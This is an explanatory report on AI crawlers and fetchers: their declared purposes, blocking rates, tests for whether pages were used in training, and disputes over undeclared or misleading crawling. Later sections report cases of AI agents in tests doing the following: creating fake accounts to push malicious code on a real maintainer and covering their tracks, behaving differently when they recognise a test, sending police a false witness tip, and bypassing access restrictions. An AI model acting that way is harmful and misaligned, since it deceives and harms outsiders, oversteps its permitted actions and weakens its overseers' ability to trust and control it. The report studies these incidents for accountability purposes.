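| Program | Declared purpose | Files that close the whole site to it | Requests that servers refuse with a 403 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Training | 12.5% | 15.4% |
| ClaudeBot | Training | 11.5% | 27.1% |
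| PerplexityBot | Search | 4.4% | 17.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | User-triggered | 4.0% | 28.2% |
| Googlebot | Mixed | 0.3% | 3.7% |

The refusal rates exclude six countries, including Germany and Japan, whose figures began moving almost identically in late September. Elbeyoglu suspects that a single large source of traffic outweighed all other traffic in those countries.

Both columns show that sites make an exception for Googlebot. It collects pages for AI as well as for search, but few owners can do without a place in Google's results. On 15 September, Cloudflare began applying its customers' blocks on training to mixed-purpose crawlers too, unless the customer opted out, but Googlebot's refusal rate was 3.7% in October, the same as in July. An operator that uses one widely needed crawler for both search and training thus meets less resistance than one that runs a separate crawler for each and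 declares their purposes honestly.

Site owners are about a third as likely to bar ChatGPT-User in their published policies as they are to bar GPTBot, but servers refuse ChatGPT-User's requests almost twice as often. This may be partly because Radar counts requests rather than sites, so a few large sites that refuse ChatGPT-User can outweigh thousands that admit it. Some of the refused requests may also have come from impostors.

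Counting by site gives a result closer to that from the files. When Chen and colleagues tested sites ranked between 10,000 and one million in popularity, between 19.7% and 22.1% refused requests bearing the names of training crawlers, and between 7.8% and 10.9% refused requests bearing the names of user-triggered fetchers. These requests also imitated the agents they named, but that would not explain why sites refused training crawlers' names about twice as often.

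Even these refusals sometimes reflect Cloudflare's default settings rather than a site owner's decision. Cloudflare handles traffic for half of the less popular sites in that sample. Among them, 25% refused GPTBot and 9% refused ChatGPT-User, a pattern that Chen and colleagues attribute to a default rule against training crawlers.

### Who produces the figures

Cloudflare assigns the purposes, publishes the statistics and sells tools for blocking or charging crawlers by purpose. Weiss and colleagues use their breakdown to argue for single-purpose crawlers and for a market in which AI companies pay publishers. They say that Cloudflare hopes to end mixed-purpose crawling by mid-2027, and their sources include a presentation to the company's investors. Chowdhury, who proposes a rival system, points out that the company publishing these measurements "also sells the remedy". By Cloudflare's count,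 nearly 80% of leading AI companies are also its customers, so its interests don't all lie with publishers.

The other companies also have commercial interests. HUMAN Security benefits if customers worry about fake crawlers. Elbeyoglu runs SEOmator, a search-optimisation business, and warns site owners that blocking user-triggered fetchers could keep their pages out of AI answers. These interests don't make their numbers wrong, and TechnologyChecker and Elbeyoglu have both published corrections to their earlier figures. But both take their traffic data from Radar, so when their percentages match Cloudflare's, this shows that they copied the data correctly but doesn't confirm that Cloudflare classified the crawlers correctly.

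## Tests for whether collected pages were used in training

If the operator of a search crawler later adds a newspaper's article to a training set, the only traces outside the company may be in the trained model. Researchers look for them by measuring how well a model predicts a single text, by combining weak evidence from many texts, and by planting markers in pages before crawlers collect them.

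### Membership inference

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training texts. Membership inference uses this effect to infer whether a text was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defines the basic task as deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data, given the ability to query the model.

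The simplest statistic is the model's loss on the text:

```
loss = -(1/T) × (log p1 + log p2 + ... + log pT)
```

T is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A low loss means the model predicted the text well. A variant called Min-K% averages only the least predictable tokens, because most models can guess the easy ones.

A low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict. A recall notice full of stock phrases would have a low loss in almost any model. Stronger tests compare the model's loss on the text with that of a reference model that was not trained on it.

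Some early successes came from differences between the texts that had nothing to do with training. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) re-examined a benchmark that compared Wikipedia passages from before 2023, which the model had seen, with later ones. The Min-K% test reached an AUC of about 0.7. The AUC is the probability that a test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC fell to about 0.5 when the seen and unseen passages came from the same period. When the researchers replaced the training passages with older ones that the model had never seen, the AUC was 0.7 again, which showed that the test had been detecting the age of the text.

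More computing power improves these tests only a little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters. On models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the attacks' AUC stayed below 0.7.

The best current estimate comes from a randomised experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), which repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer publishes its data and training order. The researchers matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then added one randomly chosen document from each pair to the training data. The developer's own model was an almost perfect reference because it was trained on the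 same data without the added documents.

Their main analysis covered 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one document from each pair inserted once into the training data. Insertion raised the typical probability per token by about 2%, and in 85.4% of pairs the inserted document's probability rose more than its partner's. This average effect is rarely enough to identify a particular document. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test detected 3.8% of the inserted ones, and a refined statistic detected 8.8%.

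These error rates matter most when training texts are rare. Suppose a tester screens 100,000 documents, of which the developer used 200 for training. The simpler test would flag about 8 of the 200 and about 998 of the others, so more than 99% of the documents it flagged would be false positives. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar loss of precision for the method that Hayes and colleagues used.

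Some texts are easier to detect. The test caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange when its threshold was set for that source. Detection also improved with repetition, rising for scientific papers from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the figures for repeated exposure come from only about 100 pairs each.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that a publisher can't show a low loss is suspicious without knowing how the same model would have behaved if the developer had left the text out. Better statistics would not remove this objection. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to retrain a commercial model, so they can't put a limit on the rate of false accusations. Banaei and colleagues could measure that rate for OLMo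 because its developer had published what they needed.

### Dataset inference

A publisher usually cares about thousands of articles, and weak evidence from each can add up. Maini and colleagues propose a test for whole collections:

1. The publisher supplies articles that it suspects the developer used, and comparable texts that it never published, such as drafts.
2. A third party with access to the model's loss computes 52 membership statistics for each text.
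3. Using part of each set, a linear model learns which statistics separate the published texts from the unpublished ones.
4. The linear model scores the remaining texts, and a t-test checks whether the two groups' average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

The test was tried on the Pythia models, which were trained on a public collection called the Pile. The Pile includes 20 parts with known held-out texts. Given 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts from each part, the test detected training on all 20 at a significance level of 0.1. It raised no false alarms when both sets were held-out texts.

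Banaei and colleagues found that very few documents can be enough under good conditions. The table gives the number of matched pairs they needed for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

| What the tester can compare the model with | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 to 0.57 | Not reported |
| The published model from before this training stage | 0.603 | 87 |
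| A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The same training run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

A newspaper testing a commercial model would usually be in the first row.

The documents in each pair also have to be alike in everything except whether the model trained on them. In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that nobody had inserted became about 4% more predictable per token, because the model had trained on other papers. Inserting a paper added only about another 2%. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more documents would not correct this kind of error.

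Suitable comparison texts are hard to find. Drafts differ from edited articles, and *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even ordinary differences between blog posts caused significant false positives. It proposed generating the unpublished comparison texts with a language model instead. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried this method on small datasets and got the right answer in 12 of 32 cases. In most of the other cases, the test missed data that the developer had used.

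Zhang and colleagues add that publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list. A developer could exclude her novels and still train on reviews and encyclopedia entries about them. The model would predict the published novel better than a version with a different name for the hero, and the test would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the book. Other sites' reports on the newspaper's washing-machine article could cause the same error.

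Newer work controls errors more carefully but still needs good comparison texts. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) test individual documents and whole collections, and can also list suspicious documents while limiting the expected share of false entries. Their guarantees assume that the known unseen documents are exchangeable with the suspected ones, meaning that nothing except training would distinguish their scores. The method also needs a small set of documents already known to be in or out of the training data. Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer might supply this information, but a developer in a dispute may refuse.

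### Marker texts

Publishers can avoid searching for comparison texts by creating them in advance. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) developed a method for this in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*. The publisher adds a random string of characters to many documents before releasing them. The test compares the model's average loss on that string with its loss on random strings that the publisher could have chosen but didn't.

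Suppose the newspaper generates 1,000 such strings, draws one at random and hides it in the code of several hundred article pages. It keeps the other 999 private. When a company releases a new model, the newspaper measures the model's loss on each of the 1,000 strings and finds that the loss is lowest on the published one.

Zhang and colleagues give a short proof of how unlikely this is without exposure. Rank the N strings by loss. For any given model, at most k of them can take the first k places. If the newspaper's draw had no influence on the model, the published string is equally likely to be any of the N, so:

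```
P(published string is in the first k places) ≤ k/N
```

With k = 1 and N = 1,000, the chance is at most 1 in 1,000. The newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the company's training methods, because the randomness comes from its own draw. The calculation does need several assumptions:

- Every string had the same chance of selection. A dated record of the list and the draw, lodged with a third party, would help to prove this.
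- The draw could affect the model only through the marked text. The string should therefore mean nothing to readers, so that nobody quotes or discusses it.
- The newspaper chose the marker, the model and the rule for success before looking at the results. If it tested ten unexposed models, the chance of at least one false success could be about 1%.

The probability that the company is innocent depends on both the test result and how likely exposure was before the test. The result alone therefore does not mean that the company has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being innocent.

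To check whether large models retain such strings, Wei and colleagues tested the open model BLOOM-176B on hashes, or random-looking codes, from Stack Exchange posts in its training data. The test reliably detected hashes that occurred at least about 90 times, and it detected some of the longest with only 12 occurrences. In experiments with small models, markers became harder to detect as the training set grew, but not if the model grew too.

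The method's main limitation is that publishers must mark articles before crawlers collect them. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that developers can remove the markers, and that the test needs token probabilities, which some commercial services restrict. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) found that all but one of the data-cleaning procedures it reproduced left invisible marker characters in place. However, some procedures might give the marked text a low quality score and discard it.

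*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) uses invented facts instead, such as "Heritage Pie is from Argentina". These resemble ordinary text, so filters are less likely to remove them, and a tester can check for them by asking the model a question. But people are more likely to repeat a readable claim than a random string, which would undermine the calculation above. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) gives a provable limit on false positives but demonstrates its method on fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training than pretraining, which uses most of the web pages.

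### Tracing a text to a crawler

A successful marker test shows that the model was trained on the marked text, but not that a particular crawler collected it. Another site may have copied the article with its hidden string, the newspaper may have licensed its archive to a data supplier, or the developer may have used a public collection such as Common Crawl. If every visitor received the same marker, the newspaper can't tell which route the text took.

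A website could give each visitor a different marker. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this on 20 test websites, varying the names, places and other details for each combination of user-agent string and network. After two months, they asked 22 chatbots about the sites and looked for those details in the answers, getting usable results from 18 of the chatbots.

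The chatbots often got the text through another company. Claude returned details the sites had given only to Brave's search crawler, and Alibaba's Qwen returned details given only to Googlebot. The visits came from networks the search companies use, so the researchers concluded that the chatbots were getting the text from search results. The search crawler's declared purpose could then be true even though a different AI company ended up with the text.

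Seiden and colleagues say their short study probably captured only grounding, in which a chatbot looks up a page while answering and can repeat a marker without having been trained on it. Taking the page down before testing doesn't rule out grounding. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned details from sites that had gone offline and from sites that had begun disallowing all crawlers, probably because a search engine or the chatbot's provider had kept a copy.

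To test whether a model was trained on its pages, the newspaper has to query the model with retrieval switched off. Measuring loss directly on the model meets this condition, because the tester supplies the text and the model only assigns probabilities to it. Asking a consumer chatbot a question may not meet it, because the chatbot may retrieve the page before answering.

Seiden and colleagues suggest running their method for longer to study training. If the newspaper gave OAI-SearchBot its own marker across hundreds of pages, and an OpenAI model later ranked that marker first, the newspaper would have much better evidence than a shared marker could provide. It would still have to confirm that the visits were genuine and that nobody had republished the marked copies. It would also need to have disallowed GPTBot, because OpenAI may use one crawl for both search and training if a site allows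 both bots.

### When a test finds nothing

A negative result is weak evidence that an operator kept its word. In the OLMo experiment, the simpler test missed 96% of the documents that the model had seen once, even with an almost perfect reference. Traces also fade, and documents inserted near the start of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. Further training to turn the model into an assistant left 89% of the average effect.

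The way a developer processes a page can also hide its use in training. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers in one file format and tested them in another, the effect was about a third as large. If the developer strips an article of its layout and rewrites it, the newspaper might find even less. A filter may also have removed the marker but kept the article. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorisation, shows that inserted texts leave weaker traces in larger training sets.

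Partial use also makes collections harder to test. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a test that uses a model's written answers, without probabilities, but it can fail if the developer used fewer than half of the texts. Any test covers only the model being tested. The operator may have trained a different model on the pages, or may still have them in storage.

### Checking from the inside

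The company can look up whether an article was in a training set if it has kept records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording the source, collection method and licence of each part of the data, how the developer filtered it, and which versions the developer used for training. The company could answer the newspaper's question from such records if they also identify the crawler that fetched each page. An outsider who receives a summary, as Britain's competition regulator does in compliance reports, still has to decide whether to believe the underlying records.

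Cryptography can at least reveal whether a company later changed its training records. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that begins with a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the dataset. After each training step, or at chosen checkpoints, the developer records which documents it used and a commitment to the model's updated parameters. Each entry depends on the one before, so later changes would be detectable. But the paper acknowledges that its checks do not verify that the training ran as recorded. A developer could list only permitted articles and train on others.

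Zero-knowledge proofs could close that gap. They let a company prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing private data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a design in which the developer commits to its dataset and model and proves that the model was trained on that dataset. Auditors can then request further computations, which might include a search for the newspaper's articles. The survey calls proofs of training substantially harder than proofs of a model's individual answers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies proofs to the smaller task of fine-tuning and warns that verifying training is "hollow without credible claims about the data".

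Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that proving the whole training process still takes too much computation to be practical for large models. In their method, which needs less computation, the developer commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses texts to test it on. For the operations they measured, a proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking it took less than half a second. The method verifies the developer's claims about the model's results without access to the training data, so the newspaper could not use it to find out whether its article was in that data.

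An auditor could also repeat part of the training if the developer supplied the data, their order and a starting checkpoint. A few open projects aim to allow this kind of scrutiny, including *OPEN-1B* (2026), subtitled "A Fully Auditable Training Run". Commercial developers rarely disclose this much.

Even a complete proof would cover only one model and one dataset. It could show that an article was in the data, but the name of the crawler that fetched it would be a label the operator had attached before making the commitment. An auditor would have to check that label against the newspaper's own server log.

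## Reported cases of hidden or false declarations

A newspaper can check an operator's labels against its own server log only if the operator's programs identified themselves when they visited. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the answer engine Perplexity of making some visits without identifying itself.

### Perplexity and the ordinary browser

The accusation began when Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity could still get at their content after they had blocked it. They had disallowed Perplexity's programs in robots.txt and set up firewall rules, which refuse a request outright. The rules covered both of Perplexity's declared names, PerplexityBot for search and Perplexity-User for users' requests. Corral, Singhal and colleagues write in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that Cloudflare confirmed the blocks were working and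 then set up its own test.

The team bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody could have discovered from public sources. Each had a robots.txt file disallowing all automated access and a firewall rule blocking Perplexity's declared bots. When the team asked Perplexity's answer engine about the domains, it described their content in detail.

Cui and colleagues had asked ChatGPT about music charts and film scores, which were also available elsewhere. The text on Cloudflare's domains was not, so a detailed answer meant that some program had fetched it.

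According to Corral and colleagues, after the firewall refused Perplexity's declared fetcher, requests arrived from a program that did not use Perplexity's name. They carried the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac and came from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. When Cloudflare blocked these requests too, Perplexity's answers became less specific and drew on other websites. This is good evidence that the undeclared requests had supplied the content of the earlier answers.

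The team ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt, found a rule barring access and stopped. It also stopped when the team removed the rule but returned a block page. No unnamed visitor followed in either case. Earlier tests of ChatGPT-User had given mixed results.

Cloudflare published less evidence for its much larger claim that the unnamed program made 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million a day under the name Perplexity-User. It recognised the unnamed program's requests by a technical fingerprint built from machine learning and network signals, and had not prompted those requests itself.

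Perplexity disputed that figure. According to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*, Perplexity said the requests came from Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for other companies' agents. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase. If that is right, Cloudflare overstated Perplexity's share of this traffic by a factor of more than 60.

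Misattribution is plausible, because Browserbase's customers may have similar fingerprints, but it doesn't explain the visits to the test domains. Browserbase's other customers had no reason to visit an unlisted site just after Cloudflare had asked Perplexity about it. Perplexity's own figure also implies that some of its fetches went through another company's browsers. A site that had blocked Perplexity's two declared names might not have recognised those fetches.

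Perplexity also argued that fetching a page for a user is not crawling. It called Cloudflare's systems "fundamentally inadequate for distinguishing between legitimate AI assistants and actual threats", according to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*. Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt. Perplexity held that a site willing to show a page to a person should also show it to a program acting for that person.

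Google takes a similar view of robots.txt for its own user-triggered fetchers, so the argument has some merit for that file. It is a weaker defence of leaving out the fetcher's name. Google documents its fetchers and publishes their IP addresses, so sites can block them. Cloudflare's customers had blocked Perplexity-User to stop Perplexity from reading their pages on a user's behalf, and an unnamed visit bypassed that block.

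Both companies had something to gain. Cloudflare sells bot management and had begun campaigning about a month earlier for publishers' control over AI crawling. Perplexity, a Cloudflare customer, suggested that Cloudflare had "needed a clever publicity moment". At least one person outside Cloudflare, a site owner quoted in Werd I/O's *Perplexity AI Is Lying about Their User Agent*, also described fetches without Perplexity's declared name or addresses. Werd I/O guessed that Perplexity's scheduled crawler used the declared name and only its fetches for users did not.

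If Cloudflare's account of the test is right, Perplexity failed to declare that its visits were automated but did not give a false purpose. It made the visits after someone asked it questions, which is what Perplexity-User is for. A site that could have verified the purpose of the visits would have found nothing wrong with it.

Repeating the test now would not show what happened in 2025, because Corral and colleagues expected the behaviour to change as soon as they published. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its verified bots and added the unnamed traffic to a blocking rule that even its free customers can use. The removal could explain why Cloudflare had verified none of the Perplexity-User requests in Watanabe and Nakayashiki's 2026 data, but it does not explain why nearly all of those requests came from unlisted networks.

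Browserbase has since written, in *Billions of agents, one internet*, that agents will need to identify themselves but will do so only if sites don't indiscriminately harm them for it. The company now signs requests with Web Bot Auth. A lawsuit by Amazon has also raised the question of whether Perplexity's software must identify itself.

### Common Crawl and the uses of an open archive

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2007 and publishes them as a free archive. Its crawler identifies itself as CCBot, so site operators can tell who is visiting. The controversy is about what happens to the pages after they are collected.

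Reisner (2025), in *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, an investigation for The Atlantic, accused Common Crawl of giving AI companies a back door to paywalled news articles. In passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*, Reisner names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon as having trained models on the archive. He also writes that Common Crawl "appears to be lying to publishers" and masking the archive's contents.

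Reisner could test Common Crawl's statements because the archive is public. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* singles out this part of the investigation for praise. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can search those companies' stored pages this way.

One of the checks concerned The New York Times, which had asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove its articles. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, a Times spokesperson said in November 2023 that Common Crawl had complied. Reisner found many Times articles still in the archive. When the spokesperson learned of this, he said the paper understood that Common Crawl had deleted "the majority of the Times's content".

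Skrenta (2025), who runs Common Crawl, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* on the day the investigation appeared and called the accusation of lying false. He explained that the archive's file format does not allow edits after publication without breaking the files. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves that publisher's pages out of later crawls and blocks access to the old copies through its public search tools. The stored files may therefore still contain pages for which a search returns "no captures." Skrenta described this way of handling removals as standard practice in web archiving rather than concealment.

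The explanation seems inconsistent with the Times's understanding that most of its articles had been removed. Common Crawl may have described the process badly, or the Times may have misunderstood it. Either way, a publisher that used the public search tool to confirm a removal would have got a misleading result.

The two sides also disagree about paywalls. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises Reisner's finding that the archive holds millions of articles from publishers that normally charge readers. Skrenta says that CCBot does not log in to sites, go behind paywalls or use any method designed to evade restrictions. They could both be right if a publisher's server sends the full article to every visitor and relies on the browser to hide the text, because a crawler would then receive the article without logging in.

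These disputes are about whether Common Crawl described its own conduct accurately. Other companies made the move from research to AI training, so that is a separate issue.

Skrenta says the nonprofit Common Crawl aims to provide an open archive for "researchers, educators, journalists, and developers". It does publish such an archive, and people who train AI models are developers. Read literally, the declaration was true in 2007 and is still true. It describes what Common Crawl does with the pages but doesn't limit what others may do with them.

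A newspaper, however, uses the declaration to decide whether to let CCBot in, so it wants to know where its articles will end up. Common Crawl could not have told publishers about chatbots in 2007, but it now knows who uses the archive and could tell them with each new crawl. Skrenta acknowledges donations from some AI companies, which he says cover a small fraction of Common Crawl's needs and give the donors no control over what it collects. If an operator in that position told publishers only about research, it would omit the use that many of them care about most.

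That would make the declaration incomplete. If the operator claimed that the pages were for research only, the declaration would be false, because anyone can download an open archive and the operator doesn't control how they use it.

Some outsiders already classify CCBot by how the pages it collects are used. Liu and colleagues, for example, counted it as a training crawler. This gives site owners a more useful warning, but it hurts people who use the archive for other purposes. Chowdhury cites a warning, from an audit of 14,000 domains, that publishers reacting to commercial training crawlers also shut out archives and researchers.

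Finer labels would not solve the problem either. In the sample file for Chowdhury's terms.txt, archive crawlers may take whole articles for free, while training crawlers pay $0.002 per request. A developer that wanted a million articles for training could pay the site $2,000 or get them from an open archive for free. If the developer used the archive, the archive's crawler would have declared its purpose truthfully, and the developer would never have declared anything to the site.

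### Fake accounts in a security test

In the disputes over Perplexity and Common Crawl, people decided how a program would present itself. AI agents can also make false statements that nobody at the operator chose.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tested how well AI models could attack computer networks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 runs involved its model Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all.

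In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The fake accounts were undeclared automation because they passed for people. The agent also misrepresented the code's purpose. The institute reports that nobody instructed the agent to deceive and that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". It also accepts that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour.

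The two organisations agree on the main events. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). It is less clear whether Mythos 5 took the maintainer for a real person. During the run it referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident for the institute using simulated websites (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Agents on long tasks rely on written summaries of their earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

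With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it went on with the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. A further section headed DO NOT ATTACK stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

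In the replays, Mythos 5's answers about harm were often accurate, but they were a poor guide to what it did when it returned to its task. If a site required every agent to declare whether its visit could harm anyone, an accurate declaration might therefore still not show what the agent would do.

The model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues found that all the clearly invalid reasons they recorded favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, but acknowledge that their evidence comes largely from the models' own statements and written reasoning.

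The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was isolated. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a statement that its tools were returning fabricated results.

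Anthropic's newer models rarely or never attempted delivery. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to training, because the newer models were much more likely to recognise the scenarios as tests of their conduct. If the models held back because they recognised a test, they may not hold back on a real website.

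### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a simpler case. It had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, which had a form for tips from the public.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a model that filled in a police tip form as a witness. The article quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of the perpetrator. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

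The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The tip was one of several incidents reported in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detected such behaviour.

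Anthropic disclosed the case itself, so the facts are largely undisputed. It is less clear whether the tip should be called a lie. A person who sent it would have been lying to the police, but the model had instructions to make up a task and perform it, and inventing a witness statement is one way to complete a form. In either case, the tip would have misled the officer reading it.

### What a valid signature would have shown

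If Anthropic had signed the request that delivered the tip, and the police site had checked the signature under Web Bot Auth, the check would have succeeded. The tip would have been in the body of the request, which the signature need not cover. Even a signed digest of the body would have shown the police only that nobody had altered the text in transit, not whether the tip was true.

The signature would still have connected the tip to an automated system run by Anthropic, giving the police a reason to be careful and a company to contact in July. It would not have proved the tip false, because a genuine witness might ask an AI assistant to fill in the form.

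Earlier doubts about signed statements of purpose concerned operators that might lie about why they are visiting. Here the operator had no apparent wish to mislead anyone and did not know what its agent had written. If the police site had required a signed purpose, Anthropic could truthfully have declared "testing", but the form would still have contained the same false account. Verifying who signed the operator's declaration does not establish whether the model's separate message is true.

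Signatures might have helped more on GitHub. If every request from the agent had carried the institute's signature, GitHub could have seen that several supposedly independent people were using one operator's system. The maintainer would have known this only if GitHub passed it on, because signatures go to the server, not to the people reading an account's comments. The agent also sent some of its traffic through Tor, an anonymity network, and a site cannot use signatures to identify the operator behind unsigned requests.

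The most direct evidence of both falsehoods was in the operators' own records. The institute noticed its incident when general security monitoring picked up the Tor traffic, rather than by watching the agent work. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and other incidents in AI companies' tests. An operator that monitors its agents could stop a false statement before it reaches a website. The website can't monitor the agents itself and has to rely on the operator's assurance that it does so.

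### Why cases can't be turned into rates

A well-documented case proves that something can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it does, because an operator that never looks for cases or never publishes them has none on record. Cloudflare tested Perplexity because customers had complained, and published a comparison with only one other company. Reisner could examine Common Crawl because it publishes its archive. The police tip became public because Anthropic searched its logs and reported what it found.

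Even where reports give a rate, it doesn't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. The behaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but those runs combined a very hard task, open internet access and disabled safeguards. In some of them, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. UK AISI writes that it can't yet say how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The 60% figure for Mythos 5 comes from scenarios that the researchers designed to invite the behaviour.

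In the largest search so far, Anthropic looked for a different kind of misconduct, cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further case of similar or greater severity.

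The figure of four in 481 million does not measure how often agents make false declarations, or even how often they break into systems, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access and Anthropic was looking for serious intrusions. An invented witness statement in a web form is much less serious. Anthropic published the result of the large scan on 9 September and found the police tip 19 days later.

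## What a court and a regulator have decided

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of undeclared fetching and removed Perplexity's bots from its verified list, which it could do without going to court. Three months later, Amazon sued Perplexity over a different product, a browser agent that allegedly shopped in customers' accounts without identifying itself. Britain's competition regulator has since dealt with a crawler that identifies itself accurately but collects pages for several purposes at once.

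### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant. If a customer asks it to buy a washing machine, it browses Amazon and places the order through the customer's password-protected account. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a summary of the case by the law firm Cooley, Amazon alleged that the Assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms of service. The allegation concerns undeclared automation rather than false purpose, since the customers did want to shop.

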